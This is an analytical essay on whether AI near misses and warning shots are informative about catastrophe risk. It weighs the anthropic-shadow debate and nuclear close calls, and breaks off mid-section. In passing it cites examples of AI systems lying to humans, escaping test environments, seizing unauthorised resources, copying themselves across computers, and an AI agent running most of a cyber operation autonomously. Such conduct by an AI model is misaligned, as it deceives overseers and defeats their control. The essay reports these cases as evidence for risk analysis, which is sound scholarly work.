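# AI near misses and warning shots as evidence about the risk of catastrophe

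## What are near misses, warning shots and censored evidence?

People usually estimate how often a rare disaster will strike by first counting how often it has struck before. This works well for a river town with a complete record of its floods. If the water has reached the market square eight times in two hundred years, residents can expect it there about once every twenty-five years. But if the town were in a narrow valley, the largest floods would sweep away both the town and its records. The town could then have two hundred years of accurate records that include no flood of that size, however common such floods are in similar valleys, because a town that had suffered one would have no records left.

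The valley town is an extreme case of an *observation selection effect*, a distortion that arises because data exist only where somebody was there to gather them. Anders Sandberg's *Observer selection effects*, notes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a milder case from the Second World War. Analysts counted the bullet holes on returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not returned. Wald could correct for the missing planes because he knew they had taken off, but a civilisation estimating its own risk of extinction has no record of how many civilisations there were to begin with.

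Some writers hold that humanity is in the valley town's position with nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so our survival so far is weak evidence about how dangerous they are. Artificial intelligence seems different at first, because its failures have mostly been small and the people who saw them survived to report them. Whether the record of these failures is a good guide to the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on several things that the flood comparison doesn't distinguish, so they need separate names.

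### Incidents, near misses and catastrophes

A *catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control, whether or not anyone survives to record it. An *incident* is an event short of catastrophe in which an AI system acts outside the limits that people set for it or causes unintended harm. The examples in Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, range from an easy case, in which a laboratory notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, to a hard one, in which a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

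A *near miss* is an incident that could have become a catastrophe if some further step had gone differently. The familiar examples involve nuclear weapons. In September 1983, as Sandberg recounts, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov departed from protocol and so kept a false alarm from escalating. Calling this a near miss depends on a belief about what would have happened with another officer on duty, and that belief could be wrong. People can't tell how close an incident came to catastrophe from the incident alone, which is one reason why their lists of near misses differ in length.

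Official counts of AI incidents use a different vocabulary. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy states), reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard", and this category includes near misses. A system that breaks out of a test environment and damages nothing is therefore an OECD hazard, though it is an incident in the sense given above. An "AI disaster", which the paper defines as disrupting a community or a society and possibly exceeding its capacity to cope, can fall far short of a catastrophe.

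### From incidents to a hazard rate

The quantity that everyone would like to know is the *hazard rate*, the expected number of catastrophes per unit of time. (The phrase comes from statistics and has nothing to do with OECD hazards.) It splits into two parts. The *incident rate*, r, is the expected number of incidents per unit of time, including any that escalate. The *escalation probability*, c, is the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. If every catastrophe starts as an incident, then

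hazard rate = r × c.

The condition matters because a catastrophe that began without a recognisable incident would add to the hazard rate but not be counted in either factor. Also, c is an average over very different events. The attempt to open a Bitcoin wallet and the self-copying program each count as one incident, though hardly anyone would think them equally likely to escalate.

Suppose there are 20 incidents a year and one in a thousand escalates to catastrophe. The hazard rate is then 0.02 a year, or one catastrophe every fifty years on average, and the chance of at least one within a decade is about 18 per cent. If a thousand separate worlds ran this risk for ten years, about 180 of them would suffer a catastrophe. A third quantity, the *survivor probability*, s, is the chance that observers able to study the record remain after a catastrophe, and it determines how many of those 180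 worlds still have someone to study what happened.

The danger is the same in all three of these cases, with catastrophe striking 180 of a thousand worlds, but the share of stricken worlds that leave a history book, s, varies. If s is 1, every world leaves a book, and 18 per cent of the books contain a catastrophe. If s is one half, only 90 of the stricken worlds leave a book, so about 10 per cent of the 910 books contain a catastrophe. If s is zero, only 820 books remain, and all of them describe a peaceful decade.

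Writers on extinction risk use the term *anthropic shadow* for both the unobservable histories and the bias they supposedly cause. According to the entry *Anthropic shadow* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, this bias leads people to underestimate the true risk. But each observer sees only one history, and critics such as the philosopher Teruji Thomas deny that the unobservable ones should matter to that observer in the way the argument supposes.

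A further complication for AI is that the number of survivors does not determine s. A catastrophe that removed human control might leave billions of people alive, but some or none of them might still be free to study what had happened.

### Three ways for an event to go missing

*Survival censoring* is the absence from a record of events that would have wiped out the people keeping it. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) state that, for cosmic disasters, observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. More careful record-keeping does not help with this, but a record that does not depend on the observers' survival can. Sandberg's example is the Moon, whose craters would be there even if an asteroid had wiped out life on Earth.

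Events also go missing because nobody notices them, and this filter, *detection*, can hide an event's cause even when the event itself is recorded. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis of which disasters might change policy, considers a pandemic that somebody created with the help of an AI model. Such a pandemic could kill millions without anyone learning that AI was involved. The company running the model would probably have kept the relevant conversation only if its safeguards had classified it as dangerous, and safeguards too weak to prevent the misuse may also be too weak to flag it. A careful user could spread the work over several accounts and several companies' models, or avoid hosted models altogether. The virus itself might carry no sign of how its makers designed it, and scientists still haven't settled even where COVID-19 came from.

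The last filter is *disclosure*, because somebody may know about a failure and not report it. The same analysis points out that a company that found the incriminating conversation might prefer to conceal it. But companies sometimes do disclose. In 2025 Anthropic itself reported that an AI agent running on its product Claude Code had carried out most of a cyber operation autonomously. Public databases depend on these decisions. When *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) described the OECD's incident monitor, the monitor drew its cases from reputable media outlets, with plans to accept submissions from others later. Somebody therefore had to notice a failure, and a journalist had to hear about it and find it worth publishing, before the monitor could count it.

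The record of AI failures is "uncensored" only in the sense that it is free of survival censoring, which removes events that leave no one alive to report them. Failures can still be missing because nobody detected or disclosed them. If a company's monitoring misses half of its systems' failures and its lawyers keep half of the rest private, three quarters are missing from the public record. Logging, outside audits and reporting laws can recover some of these failures, but no reporting law can recover events removed by survival censoring.

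### How evidence changes an estimate

The usual way to reason from such records is *Bayesian updating*. One starts with some degree of confidence in each of several hypotheses, then works out how probable the evidence would be if each were true, which is called the hypothesis's *likelihood*. Confidence then shifts towards the hypotheses with higher likelihoods, in proportion to those likelihoods. Suppose a newcomer to the riverside town thinks it equally probable that the yearly chance of a great flood is 1 in 20 and that it is 1 in 200. Twenty years then pass without one. The chance of this was about 36 per cent under the 1-in-20 hypothesis and about 90 per cent under the 1-in-200 hypothesis. Because even a dangerous river can go 20 years without a great flood, the newcomer's confidence in the 1-in-20 hypothesis should fall only from 50 per cent to about 28 per cent.

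Sandberg applies the same method to nuclear war. He treats the years as independent, starts by assuming that every yearly probability of war between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and updates on seventy years without one. The average estimate is about 1.4 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.07 to 4.1 per cent. The width of that interval gives a fair idea of how little seventy years without nuclear war can establish on their own. Sandberg adds that the calculation does not account for observation selection effects.

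Evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis gives no reason to favour one over another. Survival censoring might make a quiet record uninformative in this way. In the valley town, the chance of twenty quiet years is high if great floods are rare and lower if they are common. But the chance of twenty quiet years *given that somebody is there to read the book* is 100 per cent on both hypotheses, so a reader who uses that figure learns nothing from the quiet years about how common great floods are. Much of the philosophical dispute is about which of the two probabilities the reader should use.

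### Strict and loose senses of "warning shot"

A *warning shot* is an incident that people take, or should take, as a sign that a much worse one is possible. This definition is broad because authors differ over how severe the incident must be. In the strict sense, it must be a disaster. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* defines it as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by making people worry more about future catastrophes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to build advanced AI, likewise uses the term for a limited disaster that would serve as AI's "Chernobyl moment".

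Carlsmith uses the term much more broadly. He expects that if weak systems tend to seek power against their makers' wishes, they will show it in ways that people notice and correct. He calls these episodes warning shots, whether or not they cause harm. Examples include lying to humans, breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources. Researchers may even provoke the behaviour on purpose, in settings where they are confident they can control it. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, a reference page for newcomers, gives an example that fits the broad sense but not the narrow one: a system tries to escape its safeguards, and its overseers detect the attempt before it does any damage.

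People disagree about how much a warning shot must change opinion, as well as how severe it must be. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, defines it as an event that makes governments, researchers and other relevant people take the danger much more seriously, and that changes the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical. His example is a system about as clever as a very clever politician which escapes, tries to take over the world and gets as far as North Korea. One reply objected that this threshold is so high that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics. AISafety.info, by contrast, suggests that COVID-19 could count as a warning shot.

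An event that does little harm can still have a large effect. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a research group's list of such events in the history of other technologies, rates the harm from the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 as too small to measure. Yet the accident reinforced a tightening of nuclear regulation that was already under way, and no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted by a commenter under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that calling something a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. By definition nothing bad happened that time, so people can disagree about whether it was a warning or a minor bug. The EA Forum's definition, by contrast, requires that something very bad has happened.

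These differences in definition affect forecasts. "There will be a warning shot before any AI catastrophe" is a much bolder prediction if only a disaster with mass deaths counts than if catching an AI in a lie in a laboratory is enough. The broad definition also combines two questions that need different evidence, whether people take an event as a warning and whether they should. The first is about how people react, while the second depends on how much more probable the event was if AI is dangerous than if it is not.

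### The argument from witnesses

The case for treating AI as special is that partial AI failures leave witnesses. When a system breaks out of a test environment or attacks somebody's computers, there are still engineers, logs and victims who can report it, whereas a full nuclear war or an engineered plague might leave no survivors. On this argument, the record of AI failures is free of survival censoring, so it is better evidence about the risk of catastrophe than the close calls of nuclear and biological history.

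The comparison is somewhat odd because nuclear close calls also left witnesses, such as Petrov. Every close call on a list is one that people survived, so the argument must be about events that are not on the lists. It holds only if AI failures come in many grades of severity, most of which people survive and record, while a nuclear crisis tends to end either safely or in total destruction.

Even granting that, the conclusion depends on three questions. The first is whether survival censoring biases anybody's estimates. If the critics of the anthropic shadow are right, a record free of it has little advantage over the nuclear record. The second is whether AI is really less subject to it. The fact that people survive small failures is no evidence that anyone would survive a large one, and s could be as low for an AI catastrophe as for any other. The third is whether a record without survival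 censoring measures the hazard rate. In the example above, a decade of complete and honest reporting would yield about 200 incidents, which would give a good estimate of r but much less information about c, the chance that an incident escalates. If one incident in a thousand escalates, the chance of a decade without catastrophe is about 82 per cent; if one in ten thousand does, it is about 98 per cent. A decade without catastrophe therefore favours the lower hazard rate by a factor of only 1.2, even though the two rates differ tenfold.

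## Does the fact that we had to survive bias the record?

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes the usual argument that estimates of risk are biased because only survivors can make them. Its arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion people usually draw from it is probably wrong.

### The model behind the shadow

The model covers a single stretch of the past, say a million years, in which one enormous disaster may have happened. The authors' example is an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, which on one hypothesis cut the human population to about a thousand some 74,000 years ago. P is the probability that the disaster happens during the period, and Q is the probability that humanity survives if it does. (Q is the survivor probability, s, under another letter.)

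Anybody who looks back over the period must belong to a species that survived it. Either there was no disaster, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and humanity lived through it, which has probability PQ. Among the histories that leave somebody to look back, the share with a disaster in them is therefore

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This is smaller than P whenever Q is less than 1. Dividing P by it gives the overconfidence factor,

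(1 − P + PQ) / Q,

a quantity that Ćirković had already defined in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In the authors' example P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and the factor is 5.5. A thousand imaginary worlds make it easier to see why. The disaster strikes 500 of them and kills everyone in 450. That leaves 550 inhabited worlds, and 50 of those have the disaster in their past. The survivors find it in about 9 per cent of their histories, although it struck half of all worlds, and 50 per cent is 5.5 times as large as 9.1 per cent.

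For a given deadliness, the factor is largest when the disaster is rare. With Q still at 0.1, lowering P to 0.01 raises the factor to 9.9. The factor also rises as the disaster becomes deadlier, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The paper concludes that for events certain to extinguish humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Ćirković and colleagues focus on natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They expect the shadow to matter where estimates of frequency rest largely on the Earth's own record. The Moon's craters are of limited use as a second record because, they point out, nobody can yet date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago. They also see a possible trace of the shadow in a plot of the Earth's craters by size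 and age, which shows almost no very large recent craters. That is weak support, because very large impacts are so rare that a short recent period would contain few of them anyway.

The only man-made danger that Ćirković and colleagues discuss at length is the particle accelerator. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees argued that accelerators could not set off a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the Earth and much else, because cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this is not reassuring, since no observer could have found that cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth. They don't apply their model to the history of nuclear crises or to AI, though others have since extended the reasoning to nuclear close calls.

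### From a coin to a supervolcano

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that unobservable histories are essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. He starts with a case that nobody disputes and changes it a little at a time until it becomes the disputed one. Anyone who believes in an anthropic shadow then has to say which change introduced it.

He calls the undisputed case *Ordinary Coin*. Jacob flips a coin n times to find out P, its chance of landing heads, and gets heads with frequency f. This result is most likely if P equals f, and the more flips he makes, the more strongly the evidence favours values close to f. Suppose 40 per cent of the flips are heads. After 20 flips, a fair coin is still about two-thirds as likely to have produced that result as a coin with a 40 per cent chance of heads. After 400 flips, it is about one three-thousandth as likely. Whatever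 open-minded view Jacob started with, he should end up confident that P is near f.

In *Barking Dog*, Jacob's dog Gemma watches the flips. Each time she sees heads, there is a known chance, 1 − q, that she barks, but she never does. If Jacob didn't know the number of heads, her silence would be evidence that there were few, and so evidence about the coin's bias. But he has counted them. If there were seven, the chance that Gemma stayed quiet is q⁷, whatever the coin's bias. Her silence therefore gives him no further evidence about the bias, and he should still think that P is near f.

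*The Martians* replaces heads with volcanic eruptions. Before each generation on Earth, a supervolcano erupts with chance P, and life survives each eruption with chance q. The inhabitants of Mars face no such danger. Jill, who belongs to the nth generation of Martians, learns that eruptions on Earth have occurred with frequency f and that none was fatal. Her evidence has the same structure as Jacob's, with a fatal eruption in place of a bark, but the number of people who ever live now depends on the eruptions. Thomas thinks this makes no difference, because it would be strange if ordinary reasoning about coin flips tacitly relied on an assumption about how many people the flips would bring into existence.

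The disputed case is *Supervolcano*. Jack belongs to the nth generation on Earth and is Jill's contemporary. They have the same geological record, but only Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption in the Earth's past. Thomas asks what Jack knows that Jill doesn't. They can agree on the value of q, how often eruptions happened, that they both exist, and which generation each belongs to. Jack's only additional knowledge is that he is Jack and not Jill. Given what they both know, he must be one of exactly two people, whatever the value of P, and nothing suggests that he is more likely to be Jack if eruptions are frequent than if they are rare. So if Jill should think that P is near f, Jack should too.

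A defender of the anthropic shadow might say that Jack doesn't learn from the record that no eruption was fatal, because he could have inferred it from his own existence. Thomas denies that this distinguishes Jack from Jill. Jack's inference relies on knowing that there is an nth generation on Earth, which Jill also knows. His existence alone isn't enough, because before learning anything about himself, he might for all he knew have been a Martian.

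The conclusion holds even if every eruption is fatal. Jack then knows, without examining any rocks, that there have been none. Thomas still says Jack should be confident that P is close to zero, just as he would be confident that a coin's chance of landing heads is close to zero after seeing it land tails a thousand times in a row. An estimate of exactly zero will probably be too low, but the same is true for the coin, even though nobody's existence depends on how it lands.

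### What the factor of 5.5 measures

If Thomas is right, his answer must be compatible with the arithmetic of Ćirković and colleagues. People who already know that the chance of disaster is one half can use the factor of 5.5 to work out how often survivors will find disasters in their past. Somebody reading a geological record has to do the reverse and infer the chance from the frequency.

Numbers help here, though these are not Thomas's. Take 100,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is one half, and 100,000 milder ones, where it is one in eleven. On every planet an eruption leaves survivors one time in ten. After eleven periods, this is roughly what remains:

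| | Dangerous planets | Milder planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after eleven periods | 139 | 39,100 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one eruption in the past | 54 | 3,860 |

An observer on an inhabited planet might find exactly one eruption in its past. Of the surviving dangerous planets, 39 per cent have this record, compared with 10 per cent of the surviving milder ones. Those percentages alone favour the dangerous hypothesis by about four to one, and the shadow argument stops there. But this leaves out most of the evidence, because there are about 280 inhabited milder planets for every inhabited dangerous one. Counting the planets that fit the record gives 3,860 milder ones and 54 dangerous ones, or about 72 to one in favour of the milder hypothesis. Somebody who had never heard of the anthropic shadow and treated the eruptions as coin flips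 would get the same ratio.

The two effects always cancel in this way. Long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. Among long-term survivors, though, any observed frequency of eruptions is evidence that the true rate is higher. Thomas argues that the shadow argument includes only the second of these facts and so commits base-rate neglect, as a doctor does when reading a test result without asking how common the disease is.

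The cancellation is already present in the 2010 paper, though its authors don't draw it out. To cover a series of N periods, Ćirković and colleagues write α for the chance of a disaster in each period and β for the chance that a disaster is lethal. The probability that an observer exists and sees k disasters in the past is then

(N choose k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k.

The part of this expression that involves α is the formula for an ordinary coin, and survival contributes only the last term, which does not contain α. So survivors who have counted their disasters learn nothing more about how often disasters happen from the fact that they survived, although they do learn something about how lethal disasters are. Suppose they start by treating every value of α as equally likely, and then find four periods without a disaster. Their average estimate of α falls from one half to one sixth,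 even if every disaster would have killed everyone, which is hard to reconcile with having no confidence in such estimates.

### Two estimates that set survival aside

Thomas finds the same omission in two attempts to measure real risks. One is by Tegmark and Bostrom, in a version of *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* written for *Nature*. He quotes their claim that if observers need at least 4.6 billion years to arise, the Earth's survival for that long does not let us rule out, at 99 per cent confidence, that cosmic events typically sterilise a neighbourhood like ours every thousand years.

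To get around this difficulty, they used the date when the Earth formed. If such events were frequent, observers would probably find themselves on planets that formed early, before anything had destroyed their region. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the big bang, which suggests that the events are rare. They calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas objects that the calculation treats the evolution of observers as background information rather than as evidence. He takes the 13.7 billion years since the big bang as straightforward evidence and gets a lower limit of 4.5 billion years. In his view, their attempt to avoid a bias gave a weaker limit because it left out evidence.

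Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the 200,000 years or so that our species has existed. If natural causes bring extinction at a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Surviving this long is therefore about a million times more likely at a rate of one in a hundred million than at a rate of seven in a hundred thousand. But they worried that a species might need a long time to become capable of studying its own past, so that any species able to do so would find that it had survived a long time. Their adjusted calculation counts only the time since humans reached that stage, and if humans reached it very recently, the 200,000 years of survival are almost no evidence about the extinction rate.

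Thomas replies that becoming observers required surviving until then, which is evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes this evidence, the adjusted calculation gives the same estimates as the original. This assumes, as the authors do, that the time a surviving species takes to become observers does not depend on the extinction rate.

### Why the shadow is convincing

Part of the argument's appeal comes from familiar examples of biased samples. Thomas discusses a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches no fish shorter than six inches, which is no evidence of how many the pond contains. But suppose she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes is then good evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone does not settle what her evidence supports.

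He makes the same point with centenarians. If a researcher looks for ten people aged a hundred who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is no evidence for the diet. If the researcher picks ten young people at random from those who eat the diet, and all ten live to a hundred, that is considerable evidence for it. Nobody in either group of centenarians could have reported their own death, but only the first group was selected from people who had already reached a hundred.

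The question is which kind of sample humanity resembles. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an EA Forum post by Toby Crisford, describes a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green. Its inhabitants see a blue sky. Planets that still have blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average, so one could construct a "blue-sky shadow" by the same steps as the anthropic one. But correcting for it would be a mistake, because once the inhabitants have counted their catastrophes, they learn nothing more about how often catastrophes occur from the colour of the sky. Jonas Moss gave the best short defence of the anthropic shadow in a discussion under the post.

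Moss replied that this takes a bird's-eye view, from which both colours are possible. Nobody can see a world in which they don't exist, so he argued that observers should calculate the probability of their record *given that they survived*. He imagined somebody generating worlds one after another, discarding every world with a green sky and showing an observer the first blue one. The observer was bound to see a blue sky, so in this case conditioning on it is correct, and the shadow appears.

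Crisford agreed about that procedure but denied that it describes our situation. If there is only one inhabited world, nobody keeps making replacements until one survives. He gave the example of a game of Russian roulette in which a player chooses at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in a thousand and the other once in a thousand, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is treated as given, the player has learned nothing about which gun it is and has no reason to keep it for a second round. Yet an outside observer would bet on a player who plans to keep the same gun, because that player has about an even chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about one chance in a thousand.

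Moss first thought it obvious that the player had learned nothing. He later accepted that it was incoherent to condition on survival when forming beliefs but not when acting on them, and he withdrew his original argument. He remained uncomfortable with pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence. That discomfort is reasonable, but it isn't a rule for estimating probabilities, and the only rule he had proposed implies that the player should switch guns.

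### Deciding before the danger

Christopher King's *Anthropically Blind*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, generalizes the connection with action. He supposes that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. Before each flip, a player states the chance of a one and earns points for accuracy, which turn into cookies for a friend. If the coin comes up one, the player dies, but the friend keeps the cookies. What chance should the player state after seven zeros in a row?

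If survival carries no information, the coin is still as likely to be fair as not, and the answer is one in four. Ordinary updating gives one in 258. King asks the player to choose a policy before the first flip. Answering one in 258 earns the most cookies, so even a player who intends to reason by the shadow would decide beforehand not to. King therefore calls the shadow "reflectively inconsistent".

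King also argues that a string of lucky escapes does not support the anthropic shadow. Suppose that accidents kept disabling a machine that some people thought would destroy the world. The accidents would be evidence that some mechanism kept stopping the machine, and the longer they continued, the more one could rely on it. A commenter objected that if death required several coins to all land on one at the same time, the danger could still be high after a long run of survival. King accepted the calculation but pointed out that it would be the same if the coins unlocked a diamond instead of causing death. A run of escapes can indeed be weak evidence of safety when a catastrophe needs several failures to coincide, but this is true whether or not the catastrophe would kill anyone.

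King acknowledges that the argument applies only to someone who existed before the danger and could have planned how to reason about it. He was born after much of the Cold War's danger had passed, so he has to add that it would be odd if the world's risks had changed at his birth. The argument fits AI incidents better, because most of the people now weighing the incidents of 2025 and 2026 were alive before any of them happened. They could have decided in 2020 how to interpret a few years without catastrophe, and on King's reasoning they should have decided to treat those years as ordinary evidence about the risk.

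### Where one's place among observers matters

These exchanges involve an unsettled problem about *self-location*, or how to reason about which observer one is. Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* compares the two best-known answers. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, one reasons as if a universe were drawn according to its prior probability and an observer were then drawn at random from it. The *self-indication assumption* gives extra weight to universes with more observers, on the grounds that one is more likely to exist in them.

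The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions lead to different conclusions in the *doomsday argument*. Suppose there will be either a billion humans in total or a trillion, each equally likely at the outset, and you discover that you are human number 45,639,104. You are a thousand times more likely to have that number if the total is a billion. Under self-sampling, the odds are therefore a thousand to one that humanity will end early. Under self-indication, the larger population starts out a thousand times more likely because it contains a thousand times as many people, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

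Taylor finds that the shadow follows from neither of these theories. In her example there is a single inhabited world, and if it has a cold war, the chance of extinction is either 99 per cent or 10 per cent. A billion people live before the cold war and, if humanity survives, another billion live afterwards. For someone who finds themselves alive after it, both theories give odds of 90 to one that the risk was low, because a 90 per cent chance of survival is 90 times as large as a 1 per cent chance. The theories start with different probabilities of high risk (50 per cent under self-sampling, 43.6 per cent under self-indication) but reach the same odds because every history that still fits the evidence has the same population.

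The two theories can disagree again if the remaining possibilities differ in population, for instance because dangerous worlds face further wars and have shorter futures. Self-sampling then favours the possibilities with smaller populations. But this is the doomsday argument, which would apply to any hypothesis that implied fewer people, whether or not the hypothesis concerned events that nobody could have observed.

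The same issue arises when Thomas's argument moves from the dog to the Martians, where the number of people first depends on chance. If Jacob began without knowing who he was, learning that he was Jacob would favour worlds with few people, and his confidence in heads might no longer match the coin's known chance. Thomas responds that people in normal situations should match their confidence to known chances, and that this should not depend on the bizarre situation of having no idea who or where one is. He expects this point to be controversial. Someone who rejects it could resist his conclusion, but would also have to stop matching their confidence to the known chances of some ordinary coins.

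Crisford found one set of assumptions that brings the shadow back. The first is that there are a great many inhabited planets. Some will then survive however dangerous the universe is, so on any hypothesis it is no surprise that somebody, somewhere, is looking back on a long history. People use similar reasoning to explain why the Earth suits life so well, since with enough planets some were bound to. The second assumption is that observers must regard themselves as random members of a very particular group, those who live at the same point in their planet's history. Crisford asks how anyone would define this group. It could be everyone living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after language. With a broader group, survival counts as evidence again and cancels the shadow, leaving only a version of the doomsday argument. Bostrom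 had rejected the doomsday argument in *Anthropic Bias* because it depends on the choice of group, and Crisford thinks Bostrom's shadow argument should fail for the same reason.

No full-length reply to Thomas seems to have appeared since 2024. The closest recent work, Burock's *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (2025), supports his view. It argues that reasoning about selection applies to any set of things that might or might not enter a sample, and that observers have no special place in it. A defender of the anthropic shadow can still choose Crisford's narrow group, or treat survival as given and accept what that implies in the roulette case. There is little reason to do either, so Thomas's conclusion is probably right.

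### Twenty near misses under both views

None of these authors works out what the dispute implies for near misses, so the following arithmetic extends their reasoning. Suppose people have recorded k near misses. For simplicity, assume that these are independent and have the same escalation probability, c.

On the ordinary view, the likelihood of c is the probability that k incidents in a row fail to escalate:

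(1 − c)^k.

The survivor probability, s, does not appear in this formula. Thomas assumed that the deadliness of eruptions was known and their frequency was not, whereas here people know the number of incidents but not how dangerous each one was. His comparison still works, because a Martian who had watched the same incidents from safety would use this formula, and people on Earth know nothing more about c that would justify a different one. The formula also matches the last term in the series model of Ćirković and colleagues, where surviving many disasters is evidence that disasters are not very lethal.

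Treating survival as given changes the calculation. An incident leaves observers behind if it does not escalate, which has probability 1 − c, or if it escalates and some observers remain, which has probability cs. The probability that it did not escalate, given that observers remain, is the first of these divided by their sum. For k incidents the likelihood is

[(1 − c) / (1 − c + cs)]^k,

which has the same form as the one that Moss proposed. The table compares the two for 20 near misses. Its last column shows what happens to somebody who starts out undecided between c = 0.1 and c = 0.01.

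| Treatment of survival | s | Likelihood of c = 0.1 | Likelihood of c = 0.01 | Final confidence in c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | any value | 0.12 | 0.82 | 13% |
| As given | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| As given | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 27% |
| As given | 1 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 13% |

If Thomas is right, only the top row matters. Twenty nuclear near misses and twenty AI near misses then have the same weight as evidence about their own escalation probabilities, however many people each kind of catastrophe would kill. In that case, our survival does not bias the nuclear record, so the AI record has no advantage in that respect. It may still be better for other reasons, such as more incidents or better logs.

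If the shadow is real, the advantage depends on s. Twenty escapes shouldn't change the undecided person's view if no observer could remain after a catastrophe, but they count in full if observers certainly would. Halfway between, they count for less than they seem to, but still substantially. Michael Vassar, whom Taylor cites, argues similarly that a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone and that people would rebuild, so if such wars were common, most observers would live after one and find evidence of mass deaths in the past. Even someone who believes in the shadow can therefore learn something from the absence of such evidence.

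Whether s is higher for an AI catastrophe than for nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is a separate question, and the answer depends on what each would do to the people who might study it. Even the most favourable answer could not make AI near misses more informative than the ordinary formula allows, because the shadow, if it exists, can only remove information from a record.

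## Are AI failures less filtered by survival than nuclear or biological ones?

The argument from witnesses is mistaken about near misses, which leave witnesses in every field. Officers survive a false missile alarm, just as engineers survive finding a program outside its test environment. Survival censoring can remove the events that escalated, but it can't remove close calls from the history of a world where people survived to record them.

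AI near misses therefore have no special advantage over nuclear or biological ones. AI could differ only in what a catastrophe would leave behind, or in whether there are survivable events that fall between a close call and the worst case in severity. Those intermediate events show how often close calls go wrong, and people can count them whatever they believe about the anthropic shadow.

### What survival does to a list of close calls

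Sandberg's model of nuclear history seems at first to contradict this. In the model, international tension is equally likely to rise or fall at random, and from the highest level the world can fall into a war that leaves no observers. But observers in the surviving worlds look back on a history in which tension fell more often than it rose. The effect is stronger in deadlier versions of the model, and weaker for recent events than for distant ones.

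Such histories omit only the crises that killed everyone. Suppose, as a simpler case, that half of a thousand worlds have a crisis, and that half of those crises end in a war that kills everyone. The wars destroy 250 worlds. Of the 750 that remain, 250 have had a crisis, which is a third rather than half, so crises look rarer than they are. But all 250 crises that ended safely are still on record, and these near misses are somewhat more common among the survivors, at 33 per cent, than among the original thousand worlds, at 25 per cent.

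Sandberg's discussion of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, contains a more extreme example of the same effect. In it, a machine has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the world if it runs, and a 1 per cent chance that a blown fuse or a power cut stops it from running. Out of a thousand worlds, ten have a fault and survive, and 99 of the other 990 survive because their machine happened to be harmless. About 9 per cent of the surviving worlds therefore had a fault, nine times the true rate. The real collider did have a few mishaps, including a power cut, but Sandberg argues that a very dangerous machine should have had far more.

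Survival can still affect the record, because only surviving worlds can list their near misses. In Sandberg's model, a crisis leaves the world close to catastrophe for a while, so in the deadliest versions of the model most surviving worlds stayed calm throughout and have few close calls to report. The same would happen with AI if one failure made the next more likely. But if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, this doesn't change what people in a surviving world should infer from their own record.

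### Who would be left after a nuclear war

Before dawn on 3 June 1980, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke to a false report that Soviet submarines had launched 220 missiles at the United States. Seconds later the reported number rose to 2,200. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, bomber crews had started their engines and Brzezinski was about to recommend retaliation when new radar data showed no sign of an attack. A faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar to replace had caused the error. In January 1995 a Russian warning centre mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for an American missile. President Yeltsin had ten minutes to decide whether to respond. With two minutes left, the duty officer told him the rocket was no threat.

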